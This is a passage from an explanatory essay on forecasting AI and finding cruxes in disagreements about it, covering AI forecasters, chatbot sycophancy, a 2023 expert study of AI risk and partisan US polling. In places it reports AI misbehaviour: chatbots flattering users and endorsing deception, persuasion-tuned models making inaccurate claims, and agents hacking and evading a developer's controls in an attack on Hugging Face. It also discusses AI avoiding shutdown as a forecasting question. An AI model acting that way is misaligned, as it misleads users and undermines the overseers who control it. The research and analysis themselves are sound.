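If people's errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging a million of their estimates is only about as accurate as averaging two independent ones. Combining estimates cancels errors that go in opposite directions, but not an error that nearly everyone makes. This is why the median worked well in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament but didn't fix its AI forecasts. A survey of 1,580 AI researchers has the same limit if they read the same papers and share a sense of what is normal.

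Forecasters can make the same mistake without deliberately copying each other. Many forecasts of AI progress extend METR's time-horizon trend, so if METR's tasks are unlike real work, all of those forecasts will be wrong in the same direction. When several people cite the same chart, it is useful to find someone who reached an estimate another way, perhaps from company revenue or from watching a hospital try to use the technology. In a meeting, it helps to have everyone write down an estimate before anyone speaks.

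### AI systems as forecasters

The newest candidates are AI systems built to forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench scores them on an index where perfect foresight earns 100 and always answering 50% earns 50. Harford reports that the typical superforecaster scores 68.9, the best specialised AI systems 68.8, ordinary people 62.8 and chatbots without special preparation a little over 61. Scores of 68.9 and 62.8 correspond to Brier scores of about 0.097 and 0.138. Even the best forecasters remain far from perfect, since someone who gave a 68.9% chance to each of a list of events that all happened would also score 68.9.

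The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top-ranked system, from a company called Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. Some of the benchmark's questions come from data such as share prices, where a machine's ability to work through many figures is a large advantage. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on the other questions, which come from prediction platforms and often concern one-off events.

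Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* had already set out several objections. The superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and today's AI systems answer different ones, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. New systems also enter every two weeks, and if enough of them try, one will pass the human score by luck. These criticisms are fair, even though Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and would lose business to cheap AI forecasts. The institute itself warns that its adjustment becomes less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

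Metaculus avoids the first problem by putting people and machines on the same questions. It compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by 20 points per question, with a confidence interval of roughly 11 to 29. In Metaculus's spring 2026 results, the lead was 1.25 points, small enough to be chance. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the lead had shrunk to 0.26 points by the summer, though four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, far more than the top ten did, which is another reason not to judge a crowd by its size.

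In the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to anyone, an AI system from the company Preseen came third in spring. Alexander reports that Metaculus's forecasters gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer contest. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reports that a bot was in first place by 20 August. De Neufville had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people, and now works with Preseen. The news agency AFP later reported that AI systems had finished first and second.

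AI forecasters are a good and cheap source of advice on ordinary questions about the next year or so. Alexander asked one whether the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040. It took five minutes, cost $8 and cited 212 sources for its estimate of 7%. A second company's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%. The agreement is reassuring, but it counts for less than agreement among three independent opinions if the two systems run on similar models and draw on the same pages.

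AI forecasters have a much thinner record on the questions that matter most for AI policy. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) identifies a gap in conditional questions, which ask what will happen if something else does. The Forecasting Research Institute tested these about a year earlier, and the AI systems of the time did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. Even a correct conditional forecast may not show what causes what. If Democrats tend to win elections when the economy is already bad, a forecaster can rightly predict a bad economy after a Democratic win without thinking the win would cause it. To test causal forecasts, the institute is using a computer strategy game, where researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what difference it makes.

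AI systems have also underestimated AI. Earlier in the summer, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2026. The question "Would a 90-day waiting period reduce the risk from AI?" is especially hard to forecast because it is conditional, causal, long-range and about AI.

Alexander describes finding it hard to defer to AI forecasters. He supports a treaty between the US and China to slow AI, and when he asked two forecasters for the chance of such a treaty that computers could verify, he got answers of 1% and 2.2%. He decided that the question was outside what they are good at. He may be right, since AI experts have often beaten superforecasters on AI. But he admits that it looks bad to reject the forecasters the first time their answers seriously conflict with his view. A way around this is to write down, before asking a system anything,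 which kinds of question you would trust it on.

### Chatbots that agree with you

Most people will ask an ordinary chatbot for advice, and chatbots tend towards sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). This is partly because companies train their models using people's ratings of answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues measured how flattery from AI affects users. When they gave models descriptions of problematic behaviour, such as deceiving someone, the models endorsed it 47% of the time on average. In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a quarrel where most outsiders would have thought them in the wrong, then read an AI reply that either flattered them or agreed with the outsiders. In another, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own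 lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Flattered participants rated themselves as more in the right, by 62% in the first experiment and 25% in the second, and were less willing to repair the relationship, by 28% and 10%. Yet they trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again, so users' preferences won't necessarily push companies to fix the problem.

In 2025, Steve Rathje and colleagues ran three experiments in which 3,285 people discussed political topics with chatbots. After a short conversation with an agreeable chatbot, people held their views more extremely and with more certainty, while a disagreeable chatbot had the opposite effect. Participants considered the agreeable chatbot unbiased and the disagreeable one very biased. The agreeable chatbot made views more extreme mainly by presenting facts that favored one side, which is hard to notice because each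 fact may be true.

Chatbots can also change people's minds when someone sets them up to persuade. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had 19 AI models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions on how to argue added up to 27%, while tailoring the argument to the individual did little. The most persuasive version moved people by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. Telling a model to pack its answers with facts worked best, but it also made the claims less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. In a separate experiment before the 2024 US election, Hause Lin and colleagues found that talking to a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. The 16-point shift came from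 a setup built to be as persuasive as possible, so 4 points is probably closer to what an ordinary campaign could expect.

In 2026, Magda Dubois and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute found that AI models were more sycophantic when users stated an opinion than when they asked a question, and became more so as users sounded more certain. Having the model first turn the statement into a question reduced sycophancy more than telling it not to be sycophantic. So it is better to ask "How likely is it that AI will do most office work by 2035, and what is the best evidence on each side?" than "I think the talk about AI taking office jobs is nonsense. Am I right?"

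Likelihood ratios show how much it matters whether a chatbot knows your opinion. Suppose a chatbot that knows your opinion agrees with it 90% of the time when you are right and 75% when you are wrong. Its agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1.2 and should raise your confidence from 50% to only 55%. Suppose that without knowing your opinion, it would agree with you 80% of the time if you were right and 30% if you were wrong. The same answer would then have a ratio of 2.7 and should raise your confidence from 50% to 73%.

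A user who has already revealed an opinion can start a new conversation, preferably with the memory feature off, and present the view as a stranger's. Asking for the strongest case for each side in separate conversations also helps. If the chatbot is equally enthusiastic about both, its enthusiasm is not evidence for either. Objecting to an answer to see whether it changes is a poor test, because sycophantic models often abandon correct answers when someone asks whether they are sure. A persuasive answer may also contain many false claims, so it is worth checking another source for the one or two facts that the conclusion depends on.

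## Finding out why people disagree

Two informed people who disagree may find that their dispute depends on something they can check. They should look for a crux, a question whose answer would change a person's mind about the larger issue. A chatbot that argues whichever side its user asks for is a poor substitute for a person who really holds the other view.

Two people who disagree can begin by restating each other's case until the other person accepts the summary, as the mathematical psychologist Anatol Rapoport recommended in *Fights, Games, and Debates* (1960). Then they list the questions their disagreement may depend on, estimate how much each possible answer would change each person's view, and pick the questions that will have answers soon.

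Suppose Rosa and her brother Ivan disagree about whether their father should go on living alone. Rosa thinks there is a 40% chance that he will end up in hospital this year, and Ivan thinks there is a 10% chance. Ivan first says that Rosa is worried about the stairs. Rosa replies that she is worried about their father forgetting his heart tablets, so they don't need to argue about the stairs. She thinks there is a 50% chance that he is missing doses, and would put the risk of hospital at 60% if he is and 20% if he isn't. Ivan thinks there is a 20% chance that their father is missing doses, and would put the risk of hospital at 30% if he is and 5% if he isn't. They can find out whether he is missing doses by counting his tablets for two weeks.

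Rosa and Ivan are 30 points apart now. After the count, they will still be 30 points apart if their father is missing doses, but only 15 if he isn't. The count helps because they disagree about what it will show. If they had agreed on the chance of missed doses, the count would still have told them something about their father, but they couldn't have expected it to bring them closer. By conservation of expected evidence, each person's later credences must average out to today's, so the average gap would also stay the same as long as Rosa was the more worried one whatever the count showed.

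Some disagreements are about definitions or morals rather than facts. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on arguments about AI risk made on the Lex Fridman podcast, sorts the premises of those arguments into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. Sorting a list of possible cruxes the same way shows which ones evidence could settle.

*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) defines a good crux as a specific question that people will be able to answer, and whose answer would change their beliefs. For someone wondering about a US recession in the next two years, "Will investment in AI data centres plateau or contract in the next six months?" is a good candidate, while "Will the US economy show signs of weakness?" is too vague. To test whether AI models could find good cruxes, the researchers had eight models each propose one for each of 293 prediction market questions, then measured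 how far the market's price moved when the crux's answer came out. Even the best models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, only narrowly beat a baseline that used random timing. Stronger models have come out since, but the people who disagree still need to check any cruxes a chatbot suggests.

### Eight weeks of argument in 2023

The most thorough attempt to find cruxes about AI risk was the Forecasting Research Institute's project on the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project, which ran in April and May 2023 with 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well.

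The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours. They argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each also had a call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas, and the researchers turned the most promising into 33 questions to be forecast in ten minutes each and four to be forecast in about an hour each.

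After eight weeks, the median sceptic's estimate had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's had fallen from 25% to 20%. Little of this small convergence came from the arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them gave the political response to AI risk as their reason. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments and the public were starting to pay attention.

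Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement: the groups hadn't understood each other, they expected different things by 2030, they expected different things in the longer run, or they saw the world differently in ways that went beyond AI.

Poor understanding seems unlikely to be the main cause of the disagreement. In a final survey, each side described the other's best arguments much as the other side had. Concerned participants knew that the sceptics thought killing every human would be very hard and would require many things to go wrong. Sceptics knew that the concerned group thought nobody had worked out how to give an AI system safe goals. But the researchers judged these summaries themselves and didn't ask participants whether they accepted the other side's summaries of their views. Some participants also complained that the other group had misunderstood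 their arguments, so the study didn't fully meet Rapoport's standard.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, reports that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning about AI safety may make people worry, but worried people are also more likely to study it. The sceptics in the 2023 project read the main arguments, questioned experts from DeepMind and elsewhere, and barely changed their estimates. The researchers had picked these sceptics for their low estimates, so they may have been harder to persuade than most people.

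### What a crux is worth

The researchers tested whether different expectations for 2030 explained the gap by asking how likely each event was and how much it would change people's estimates. A crux is more useful if its answer would change someone's estimate a lot and is reasonably likely. Two AI disasters of increasing size by 2030 would have raised the median sceptic's estimate from about 0.1% to 1.3%. That question was still a weak crux for the sceptics, because they thought the disasters had only about a 0.25% chance of happening.

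Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the better cruxes with two people, each of whom has a question with a 20% chance of a "yes". A "yes" would reassure the concerned person and alarm the sceptic. If p is today's credence, q is the chance of a "yes", and p₁ and p₀ are the credences after a "yes" and a "no", then

expected movement = q × |p₁ − p| + (1 − q) × |p₀ − p|

| | Concerned person | Sceptic |
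|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe, as estimated today | 25% | 1% |
| Estimate after a "yes" (20% chance) | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| Estimate after a "no" (80% chance) | 29.7% | 0.41% |
| Weighted average of the two | 25.0% | 1.0% |
| Expected movement | 7.5 points | 0.95 points |
| Expected movement ÷ today's estimate | 30% | 95% |

The averages match today's estimates, as they should. The concerned person expects to move about eight times as far in percentage points, but the sceptic expects to move much further relative to their starting point.

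The study used a measure that gives weight to proportional changes, because its authors thought that going from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than going from 15% to 18%. It starts from entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 at a credence of 50% and 0 at complete certainty:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The value of a crux is the amount by which its answer should reduce entropy on average:

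value = H(p) − [q × H(p₁) + (1 − q) × H(p₀)]

For the concerned person, the question should reduce entropy from 0.811 to 0.769, removing about 5% of the uncertainty. For the sceptic, it should reduce entropy from 0.081 to 0.073, removing between 9 and 10%. The median participant in each group had a question about that informative.

A question matters for a decision if its answer could change that decision. Suppose a safety measure is worth taking if the risk is above 2%. The concerned person would support it after either answer, since 6.2% and 29.7% are both above the threshold. The sceptic opposes it today but would support it after a "yes". So the sceptic's question could affect what someone does, even though the answer would move the sceptic's estimate by only a point or two.

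### The best shared crux

The two people in the table were answering different questions. The best crux for both groups together was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown "in the wild".

The pair in the middle of the rankings were a sceptic, called Blake in the study, and a concerned participant, called Yael. Their estimates were 22.7 percentage points apart. Blake would stay at about 0.2% whatever METR found. Yael would go from 22.9% to 30.5% if METR found these abilities and to 19.4% if it didn't, so the gap would grow to about 30 points or shrink to about 19. Yael put the chance of METR finding them at 31.5%, and Blake put it at 15%. The researchers used a compromise of 22%, which makes the average gap afterwards about 21.7 points. On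 their logarithmic measure, the question removes 5.35% of the disagreement, which they report as a fall from 22.7 points to 21.48.

The expected convergence comes mostly from Yael becoming less worried if years pass without the dangerous abilities appearing. The question is much weaker than Rosa and Ivan's tablet count because most of the gap between Blake and Yael would remain whatever the answer.

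Some popular topics weren't cruxes. The median concerned participant gave an 80% chance that the US government would require testing of AI systems before release, and the median sceptic gave 10%. Yet neither would have changed their estimate of the risk after learning the answer. Faster US economic growth by 2030 also made no difference to the median person in either group. World economic growth above 15% in a single year by 2070 did matter, but participants disagreed about the direction, with ten saying it would mean a higher risk, eight a lower one and four no change. Some saw such growth as a sign that people could control powerful AI, while others thought it meant dangerous AI was coming.

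Each group's most informative question for 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Concerned participants would become much less worried if at least three of five named AI safety researchers halved their estimates, but the median sceptic wouldn't change their view. The most likely outcome is that the researchers don't halve their estimates, which would make the concerned group slightly more worried and widen the disagreement.

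These numbers change easily. In ten-minute forecasts, the median concerned participant said that two escalating AI disasters would put the risk at 37%. When the group spent about an hour on almost the same question, the median was 17%, below where they had started. People often don't know what would change their minds until they have thought about it for some time, and they may not know even then.

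### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups' long-run expectations differed more in timing than in direction. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant intellectual work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic said 2450. Sceptics thought that the last few tasks would take much longer, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might choose not to use AI for everything it could do.

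At one participant's suggestion, the researchers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and average well-being falling below 4 out of 10 because of AI.

| Period | Concerned group's median | Sceptics' median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Whole thousand years | 40% | 30% |

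The medians for separate periods needn't add up to the median for the whole. The groups' estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 differed by a factor of more than 160, but their estimates for the wider set of outcomes before 2100 differed by a factor of less than five. Over a thousand years, their estimates for the wider set nearly agreed. Nobody has shown any skill at forecasting that far ahead, so the agreement is little reason to believe that the true risk is 30 or 40%. It does show that many sceptics weren't dismissing the danger. For example, the sceptic who thought that a 1% and a 25% chance call for the same response was talking about the chance that 60% of humanity would die, and called both figures "too damn high".

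The remaining difference was in how the groups reasoned. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and that theories about complicated events usually fail. Concerned participants tended to start from what happened to large mammals on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. They were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. Both groups used the same kind of argument to support opposite conclusions. Sceptics said that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while the concerned group said that many things would have to go right for it to survive.

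Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. They disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone or that humans would go on living safely beside something much smarter than themselves.

### What has happened since

Most of the questions run until 2030, but events have already affected several. The table gives each group's median forecast and its median estimates of the risk if the answer is "yes" and if it is "no".

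| By 2030 | Chance: concerned, sceptics | Concerned: risk if yes, if no | Sceptics: risk if yes, if no | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | 10%, 20% | 20%, 24% | 0.12%, 0.10% | Happened |
| AI forecasts better than a team of ten superforecasters | 33%, 19% | 26%, 21% | 0.20%, 0.10% | Roughly level |
| A developer tries to disable a costly AI system after it seeks power | 30%, 5% | 30%, 18% | 0.20%, 0.12% | Arguable |
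| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25%, 1% | 25%, 23% | 1.0%, 0.10% | Related abilities shown |

The mathematics question listed the Millennium Prize Problems, so the Navier–Stokes proof meets its condition. The proof surprised both groups, but it was a poor crux, because an event can be strong evidence of what AI can do but weak evidence about whether it will kill people. If participants responded as they had said they would, sceptics should barely have changed their views, and concerned participants should have become slightly less worried.

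The question about disabling a system counted hacking and evading a developer's controls as seeking power. OpenAI's agents did both in the attack on Hugging Face, and people could argue about whether the pause that followed counts as an attempt to disable the system. The attack is also relevant to the shared crux, but it doesn't meet that question's requirement for a finding by an evaluator. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study had pointed out that "avoiding shutdown" could mean only that other copies take over when one stops, or it could mean breaking into secure private computing clusters, which is much harder.

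Neither group has clearly forecast these events better. The sceptics thought the mathematics result was twice as likely as the concerned group did, but thought the other three developments were less likely than the concerned group did. Participants never said how they would respond if several of the events happened together. Since the events are related, adding up the responses to each one would count some of the same evidence twice.

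### Agreeing about the next few years

The scenario *AI 2027* and the essay *AI as Normal Technology* both came out in April 2025. In the essay, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict gradual change like that brought by electricity or the internet. In July 2025, some of the authors from both works spent two days at a workshop looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future, and were surprised to find none.

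In November, Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in which several authors from each side list 11 points of agreement. They expected most existing benchmarks to stop being useful soon, but thought AI might still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029. They agreed that nobody knows how to make AI systems reliably share human values, that AI shouldn't control critical systems, and that developers should be open about safety and let independent auditors check it. They also agreed that very rapid AI progress in secret would be dangerous.

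Much of the remaining dispute is about what would hold AI back. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* predicts that progress will speed up greatly once AI automates AI research. Kapoor and Narayanan think that AI would still have to learn slowly from real-world experience, and they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, also from the AI Futures Project, disputes six of Kapoor and Narayanan's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can manage the risk by controlling AI systems without giving them the right goals.

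Agreement on policy is useful because lawmakers can act on it before anyone knows which side is right. It is less reassuring when both sides make the same forecast, because both can be wrong. The article said that AI probably wouldn't be able to discover new science independently by early 2029. The Navier–Stokes proof came ten months after the article. Mathematics may not count as science, and OpenAI's staff did steer the agents, but the forecast already looks too cautious.

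Another study tested directly whether faster AI research was the crux. In a pilot published in August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters whether AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029. Progress meant growth in "effective compute", which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. For the answer to be yes, effective compute would have to grow by as large a factor in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

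The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. When both groups assumed that AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians were 20.5% and 18%, so the gap shrank from 12 points to 2.5. But they should still expect to disagree if they don't know whether the assumption is true. Suppose everyone gives it a 20% chance. For their forecasts to average 20% and 8%, the experts would have to say about 20% if the assumption turned out false, and the superforecasters 5.5%. The gap would then be about 14 points, and the average across both outcomes, weighted by their chances, would still be 12.

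Even if the experts and superforecasters in the pilot had agreed completely about the speed of AI progress, they would still have had a larger disagreement about the chances of extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The median expert gave each event a chance of more than 18%, and the median superforecaster gave each less than 0.5%. Both groups raised their estimates when they assumed that progress became three or ten times as fast, but a gap remained. Experts mostly took a threefold speed-up to mean that AGI had arrived. Superforecasters were divided about that, and they expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the most extreme outcomes. The pilot had only 18 participants, so its results can suggest where the disagreement lies but not how common it is.

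### Different assumptions or other motives

People may disagree because they started from different assumptions. In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people can't disagree if they had the same credences before seeing any evidence and each knows what the others now believe. Each must also know that the others know this, and that everyone is rational. But as *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* points out, real people probably don't start with the same credences. Someone who starts from the slow pace of most social change and someone who starts from the fate of large mammals can both reason well and still disagree widely. Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, also says that it is hard to understand one worldview while committed to another.

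The other explanation is that people have motives besides finding the truth. Someone who works on AI safety may find it hard to conclude that the danger is small, and a superforecaster with a reputation for sober judgement may not want to sound alarmist. The Forecasting Research Institute itself raised this possibility. Each group's readiness to follow its own members looks like identity-protective reasoning, in which people judge evidence by whether it suits their group. But it could also be reasonable, because when people whose reasoning you trust change their minds, they have probably seen something that would persuade you.

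The failure to agree is weak evidence about which explanation is right, because we would expect it under both. It is also common in other fields. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had worked with their opponents on a joint study. About 34% said someone had changed their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. Scholars rarely gave up their original theory, but they often came away with a more detailed understanding of the problem.

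Members of the concerned group had mostly said that new AI policies wouldn't change their estimates much, but some became less worried in 2023 when politicians began to take notice. This is a little more evidence that they weren't only defending their side, since people doing that would have had little reason to lower their estimates. But the change also suggested that warnings like theirs were working, which is pleasant to believe. Different assumptions probably explain most of the gap, since they fit what participants wrote and how the two groups reasoned about other subjects, but the study couldn't measure motives.

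A better test is whether, when the evidence arrives, people do what they said they would. If Ivan counts the tablets, finds half of them still in the box, and then decides that missed doses don't matter, Rosa has good reason to suspect that something other than the evidence is keeping him from changing his mind. By the end of 2030 most of the study's questions will have answers, and anyone can then compare the participants' new estimates with the ones they wrote down in 2023.

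## Noticing when a group is doing the thinking

If Ivan changes his mind about the tablets, he only has to admit that his sister was right. Someone whose friends, employer or political party share a view of AI may risk much more by changing it. This can lead to tribal updating, which means changing a credence because one's side has changed its position, or accepting evidence based on which side it helps. People rarely notice themselves doing this, because their group also gives them arguments for its view.

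Relying on a group isn't always tribal. A gardener who covers her seedlings whenever the owner of the local nursery predicts frost is trusting someone who has usually been right. His warning is evidence because he rarely gives it before a warm night. You can tell this trust from loyalty by asking whether the source would have said something else if the facts had been different, and whether you would have believed it. If a party leader would call the dangers of AI exaggerated whether or not they were, the statement is almost no evidence, and a follower who becomes much more confident on hearing it is showing loyalty.

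### How partisan is American opinion about AI?

Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* reports that in 2021 and 2023, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to tell the Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited about AI. By June 2025 the parties were about even, at 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats.

On other questions, Democrats are now clearly more worried than Republicans. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports on two trust questions that Pew repeated. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares 2023 with 2026, though its figures are for liberals and conservatives rather than for the parties. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares February and March 2026 with June and July.

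| Opinion | Democrats, before and after | Republicans, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI (Pew, 2024 and 2026) | 54% → 74% | 70% → 61% |
| Little or no confidence in US companies to use AI responsibly (Pew, 2024 and 2026) | 59% → 65% | 60% → 53% |
| Concerned that AI could end humanity (YouGov, 2023 and 2026) | 42% → 61% | 45% → 44% |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg, within 2026) | 77% → 80% | 53% → 58% |
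| Opposes new data centres nearby (Annenberg, within 2026) | 57% → 69% | 39% → 54% |

The YouGov figures look like tribal updating, since liberals moved by 19 points while conservatives did not move. But they don't show which group was being tribal. Liberals may have become worried because a president they dislike embraced AI, or conservatives may have ignored alarming evidence because a president they like embraced it. Both groups' changes in confidence in government could be reasonable, because a different president now runs the agencies that would regulate AI.

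Opinions of some AI companies also differ by party. In the Axios Harris poll, OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The gap for Anthropic was only 1 point in 2026, although the company had angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. If Republicans simply took their opinions of companies from the White House, we would expect them to have rated Anthropic much lower than Democrats did.

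Party loyalty alone doesn't explain the data centre figures either. Trump supports building data centres, yet Republican opposition rose by 15 points in four months, slightly more than Democratic opposition did. People may have been reacting to electricity bills and noise, which they can judge for themselves.

Democrats may have become the party more worried about AI partly by accident. Michael Macy and colleagues (2019) divided more than 4,000 people among separate online groups and asked them about unfamiliar political and cultural issues. When people could see how each party's members were answering, the parties disagreed much more than when everyone answered alone. But the party that supported a proposal in one group often opposed it in another, depending on who happened to answer first.

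### Why the polls seem to conflict

The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) calls AI "relatively nonpartisan" because 85.2% of Democrats and 84.2% of Republicans see it as a risk to society. Two months later, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans thought the risks were very serious. These findings can both be right, because the Wisconsin figures include everyone who sees AI as at least somewhat risky and so can't show whether one party feels more strongly.

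Some questions that seem to be about AI bring in older disputes. In a Fox News (2026) poll, 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans gave priority to protecting the public, but six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate AI rules with other countries and six in ten Republicans wanted to act alone. The parties disagreed about international cooperation long before ChatGPT. People who agree on the danger can also differ over what to give up to reduce it. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports a Politico poll in which 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but Trump voters in particular also wanted to stay ahead of China.

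The answer options in a poll can also affect its results. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports a mid-September New York Times/Siena poll in which voters trusted Republicans over Democrats on AI by 42% to 40%. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) had Democrats ahead by 42% to 29%. The answer options may explain some of the difference, so it isn't clear that voters turned against Republicans in those two weeks. In the Quinnipiac poll, 29% said there was no difference or gave no opinion, compared with at most 18% who chose neither party in the Times/Siena poll. When the Pew Research Center (2026) asked in July which party people agreed with on AI policy, 51% said neither. Many voters seem to have no firm view, and small differences in method can change their answers.

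Annenberg's survey supports this. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people twice, four months apart, and the correlation between their two answers about AI's effect on the country was 0.64, where 1 would be a perfect match. Individual answers shifted a lot, even though the overall result barely changed.

Polls on jobs disagree for another reason. Reuters asked people whether they were worried, while Gallup asked workers for a forecast. In Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026), 61% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans were worried about AI taking jobs in their household. *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026) found almost no gap in Gallup's large survey, where 14.1% of Democrats and 13.1% of Republicans thought technology was likely to eliminate their own job within five years. Democrats may worry more than Republicans about an equally likely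 job loss, or worry more about other people in their household.

Bloom and Makridis also show that a gap between parties can have little to do with politics. At the end of 2025, 27.8% of Democrats and 22.5% of Republicans used AI at work at least weekly. Over the whole period from 2024 to 2025, the gap was 4.8 points. 57% of the Democrats had a college degree, compared with 30% of the Republicans, and graduates use AI more. Adjusting for education reduced the gap to 0.8 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Among people of similar age, education, occupation and industry, Democrats were 2.1 points less likely to use AI often. The original gap mostly reflects education and the kind of work people do, though someone who saw only the first figures might conclude that Republicans distrust AI.

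Even where the gaps between the parties are real, they are often smaller than the agreement. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 74% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans favour more regulation. Lange (2026), in *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, points out that the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and Trump's ally Steve Bannon have both called for the federal government to act.

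### A president who changes his tone

When a party leader changes position, followers can check whether they are thinking for themselves. On 14 September 2026, according to the Associated Press, Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". On 4 October, the Washington Examiner reported, he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to deal with AI. Reuters quoted him in early November as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the US far behind China. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed robust regulation. A supporter who adopted each position in turn would have started by dismissing the danger, then accepted it along with some rules, and then resisted those rules, all in under ten weeks.

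The polls don't show that many people did this. In early May, 68% of Republicans told YouGov (2026) that AI was moving too fast. By late July the figure was 56%, according to YouGov's *Plus polling on AI, military spending, nuclear energy, and nuclear weapons*. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that about half of Republicans agreed in an AP-NORC poll published in October. Most of the drop came before the "hoax" remark, and the October figure comes from a different pollster.

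Polls taken after the remark show that many Republicans hold views at odds with it. *Trump and AI* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, found that 77% of Republicans approved of Trump's overall performance but only 40% approved of his AI policy, while 42% were unsure about it. Asked what mattered most to them in AI, 73% of Republicans chose safety and 18% chose innovation. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 5 October, a third of Republicans said the administration wasn't taking AI's risks seriously enough. A clean test would ask the same people the same question before and after a remark, and compare the change among Republicans with the change among Democrats.

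Experiments give better evidence that leaders can change their followers' views. Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope (2019) told some Americans that Trump supported the liberal side of an issue and others that he supported the conservative side. Strong Republicans tended to follow him in either direction. Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand (2023) gave 4,531 people arguments on 24 policies, sometimes adding that their own party's leader disagreed. The leader's position often changed people's views more than the arguments did, but it didn't make the arguments less effective. People seem to treat a leader's position as evidence, probably giving it too much weight, but still respond to arguments against it.

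### Camps within the AI debate

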